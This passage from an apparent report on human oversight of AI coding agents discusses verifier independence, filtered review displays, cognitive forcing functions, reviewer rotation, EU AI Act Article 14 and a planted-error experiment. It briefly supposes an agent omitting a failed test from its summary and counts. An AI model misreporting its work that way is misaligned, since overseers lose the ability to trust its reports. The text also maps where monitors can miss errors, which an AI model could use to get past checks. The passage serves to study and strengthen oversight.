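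TaskVM's verifier is only partly independent of the agent. It does not receive the agent's reasoning, but in these tests it ran on the same language model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two could make the same mistakes. It also checks only values that are visible on the screen and that someone has listed. If the user forgets to list the flight booking as protected, the verifier won't check it. Using a different model, or a simple program that compares the calendar before and after, would reduce the risk of shared mistakes. A list of everything that changed, requested or not, would reduce the risk of missing changes that the verifier doesn't check for.

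### Saying what the filter left out

A display can also state what it has filtered out and why. For instance, it might say that it shows 12 of the agent's 340 actions, and that it hid 310 because they only read files and 18 because a checker rated them safe. This takes seconds to read and gives the reviewer the total number of things the agent could have shown, which the buyer in Milgrom's model had and most reviewers lack. The counts have to come from the log, since an agent that leaves a failed test out of its summary could leave it out of the count too.

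The full record should be one click away from each item, so that reviewers can easily check anything they doubt. TaskVM does part of this by linking each value to the place on the screen where the software read it. These counts and links are a design proposal, and it is unknown how they affect the share of errors reviewers catch. Easy access doesn't guarantee that reviewers will use the record. The participants in Rovira's battlefield experiment had the map in front of them and still followed wrong recommendations.

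### Making people think before they accept

Some interfaces deliberately slow the reviewer down, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three of these in an experiment with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people had to decide before they saw the advice and could then change their answer, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups got either the advice and an explanation immediately or no advice.

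| Correct choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but participants given forcing still did much worse on those questions than those who got no advice. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly.

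Forcing did not significantly change overall accuracy, so people must have lost some of the benefit of good advice. The averages imply that they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. At those rates, forcing improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. These rough figures suggest that applying forcing to every output of a good agent would catch more errors but lower average accuracy. An organisation might still accept lower average accuracy for a few dangerous actions.

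Forcing designs also take up reviewers' time. A 30-second wait at each of 50 permission requests adds 25 minutes to a session. People found these designs more complex, and people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Developers who choose an interface by user preference may therefore choose the one with which reviewers catch the fewest errors.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Their 214 participants judged a plan and the draft based on it, answered a question about the plan, and then judged again. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One question was what the AI must have assumed to include a particular step. Another was what would happen if the most important step failed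 or changed.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions did not help further and may have done harm. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so preference was again a poor guide to what worked. The drafts always followed the plans, so the experiment does not show whether such questions help when an agent departs from its plan.

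Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which three forms of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. It also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. So a forced pause is most likely to help when the reviewer has something quick and informative to check during it. A programmer who has to wait before approving a function will gain little from staring at it, but might use the time to run a test the agent did not write.

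### Control, rotation and practice

Reviewers could also set the filter themselves. Someone who has written the rule "hide all edits to documentation" knows what is missing from the screen, which removes one danger of an adaptive filter. But people can only write rules for problems they expect, and they may forget a rule months after writing it. Experiments on operator control have mostly concerned who performs a task or how much an aid explains, and their results were mixed. Reviewer control over filters that could hide AI errors is still a proposal.

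Rotation has better support, at least in X-ray screening. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes, and their performance then declined faster and faster. Breaks can restore performance. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied changed position about every 20 minutes.

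Mitchell and colleagues propose rotation for people who oversee AI agents, but overseeing software work is very different from screening baggage. Each bag is a separate case, so a new screener loses nothing by starting in the middle of a queue. A reviewer who takes over halfway through an agent's project has to learn what the agent has already done, and may learn it from the agent's own summary. Reviewers would have less to catch up on if they switched projects at natural stopping points, though they could tire long before the next one.

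Ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring in flight simulators, but it is unknown whether regular practice without assistance keeps reviewers of AI work skilled over months. Even if it does not, each session gives the organisation an up-to-date measure of what its reviewers can do alone.

Organisations can sometimes avoid the need for vigilance. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) classified the recommendations in influential studies of people who supervise machines. Around 70% or more suggested supporting the supervisor's thinking or making better use of the surroundings, and about half suggested shorter periods of supervision or better training and incentives. Fewer than 5% suggested not using people as supervisors. These figures don't measure how well each approach works, and the rarest suggestion is often practical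 for software. For example, if an agent doesn't have permission to delete other people's branches, a reviewer doesn't need to watch for that error.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can detect anomalies, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

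The article does not set a minimum catch rate. A provider might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning or a training course, but awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Skitka's students missed just as many unannounced events after learning about such errors. Planted errors and random audits would give much better evidence that oversight works.

The Act originally would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

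### An experiment on adaptive displays

Researchers could run an experiment to measure directly whether an adaptive display weakens people's ability to catch AI errors. The participants should be professionals who already review coding agents' work.

1. Each reviewer checks a batch of unfiltered work without help. This gives a starting catch rate and false alarm rate.
2. The researchers randomly assign reviewers to a display with a fixed filter, one with a filter that adapts to the reviewer, or one whose filter only the reviewer can change. Everyone can open the full log.
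3. For four weeks, the researchers plant one error a day in each reviewer's 20 pieces of work, before the filter runs. Some of these errors will reach the screen and others will stay hidden.
4. The software records which planted errors each reviewer saw and caught, how often they opened the log, how long they took and how much sound work they rejected.
5. Auditors check a random sample of the hidden work for errors that nobody planted.
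6. Each reviewer checks a second unfiltered batch without help.

The fixed and adaptive displays should show the same amount of information on average. Otherwise, reviewers might do better with one simply because it shows more. Each reviewer in a fourth group could see the same display changes as a partner in the adaptive group, regardless of their own behaviour. If the two groups did equally well, adapting to the individual would have added nothing.

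The experiment would have to be fairly large. Detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 50% takes about 385 planted errors per group (for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level) if each result is independent. But results from the same person tend to be alike. With 20 errors per person and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the number required rises by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9,

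to about 1,100 errors, or 56 reviewers per group. Three groups would need 168 people for four weeks. That is expensive but feasible for a large AI developer, since Anthropic's vendor recruited 1,053 testers for single sessions.

The main outcome should be the share of all planted errors that reviewers catch, including errors that never reached the screen. If the adaptive group catches more of the displayed errors but fewer overall, its filter makes reviewers miss more errors than the extra attention helps them catch. If the group catches more errors overall during the four weeks but does worse than the fixed group in the final test, the display would improve detection while it is running but leave reviewers less able to work without it.
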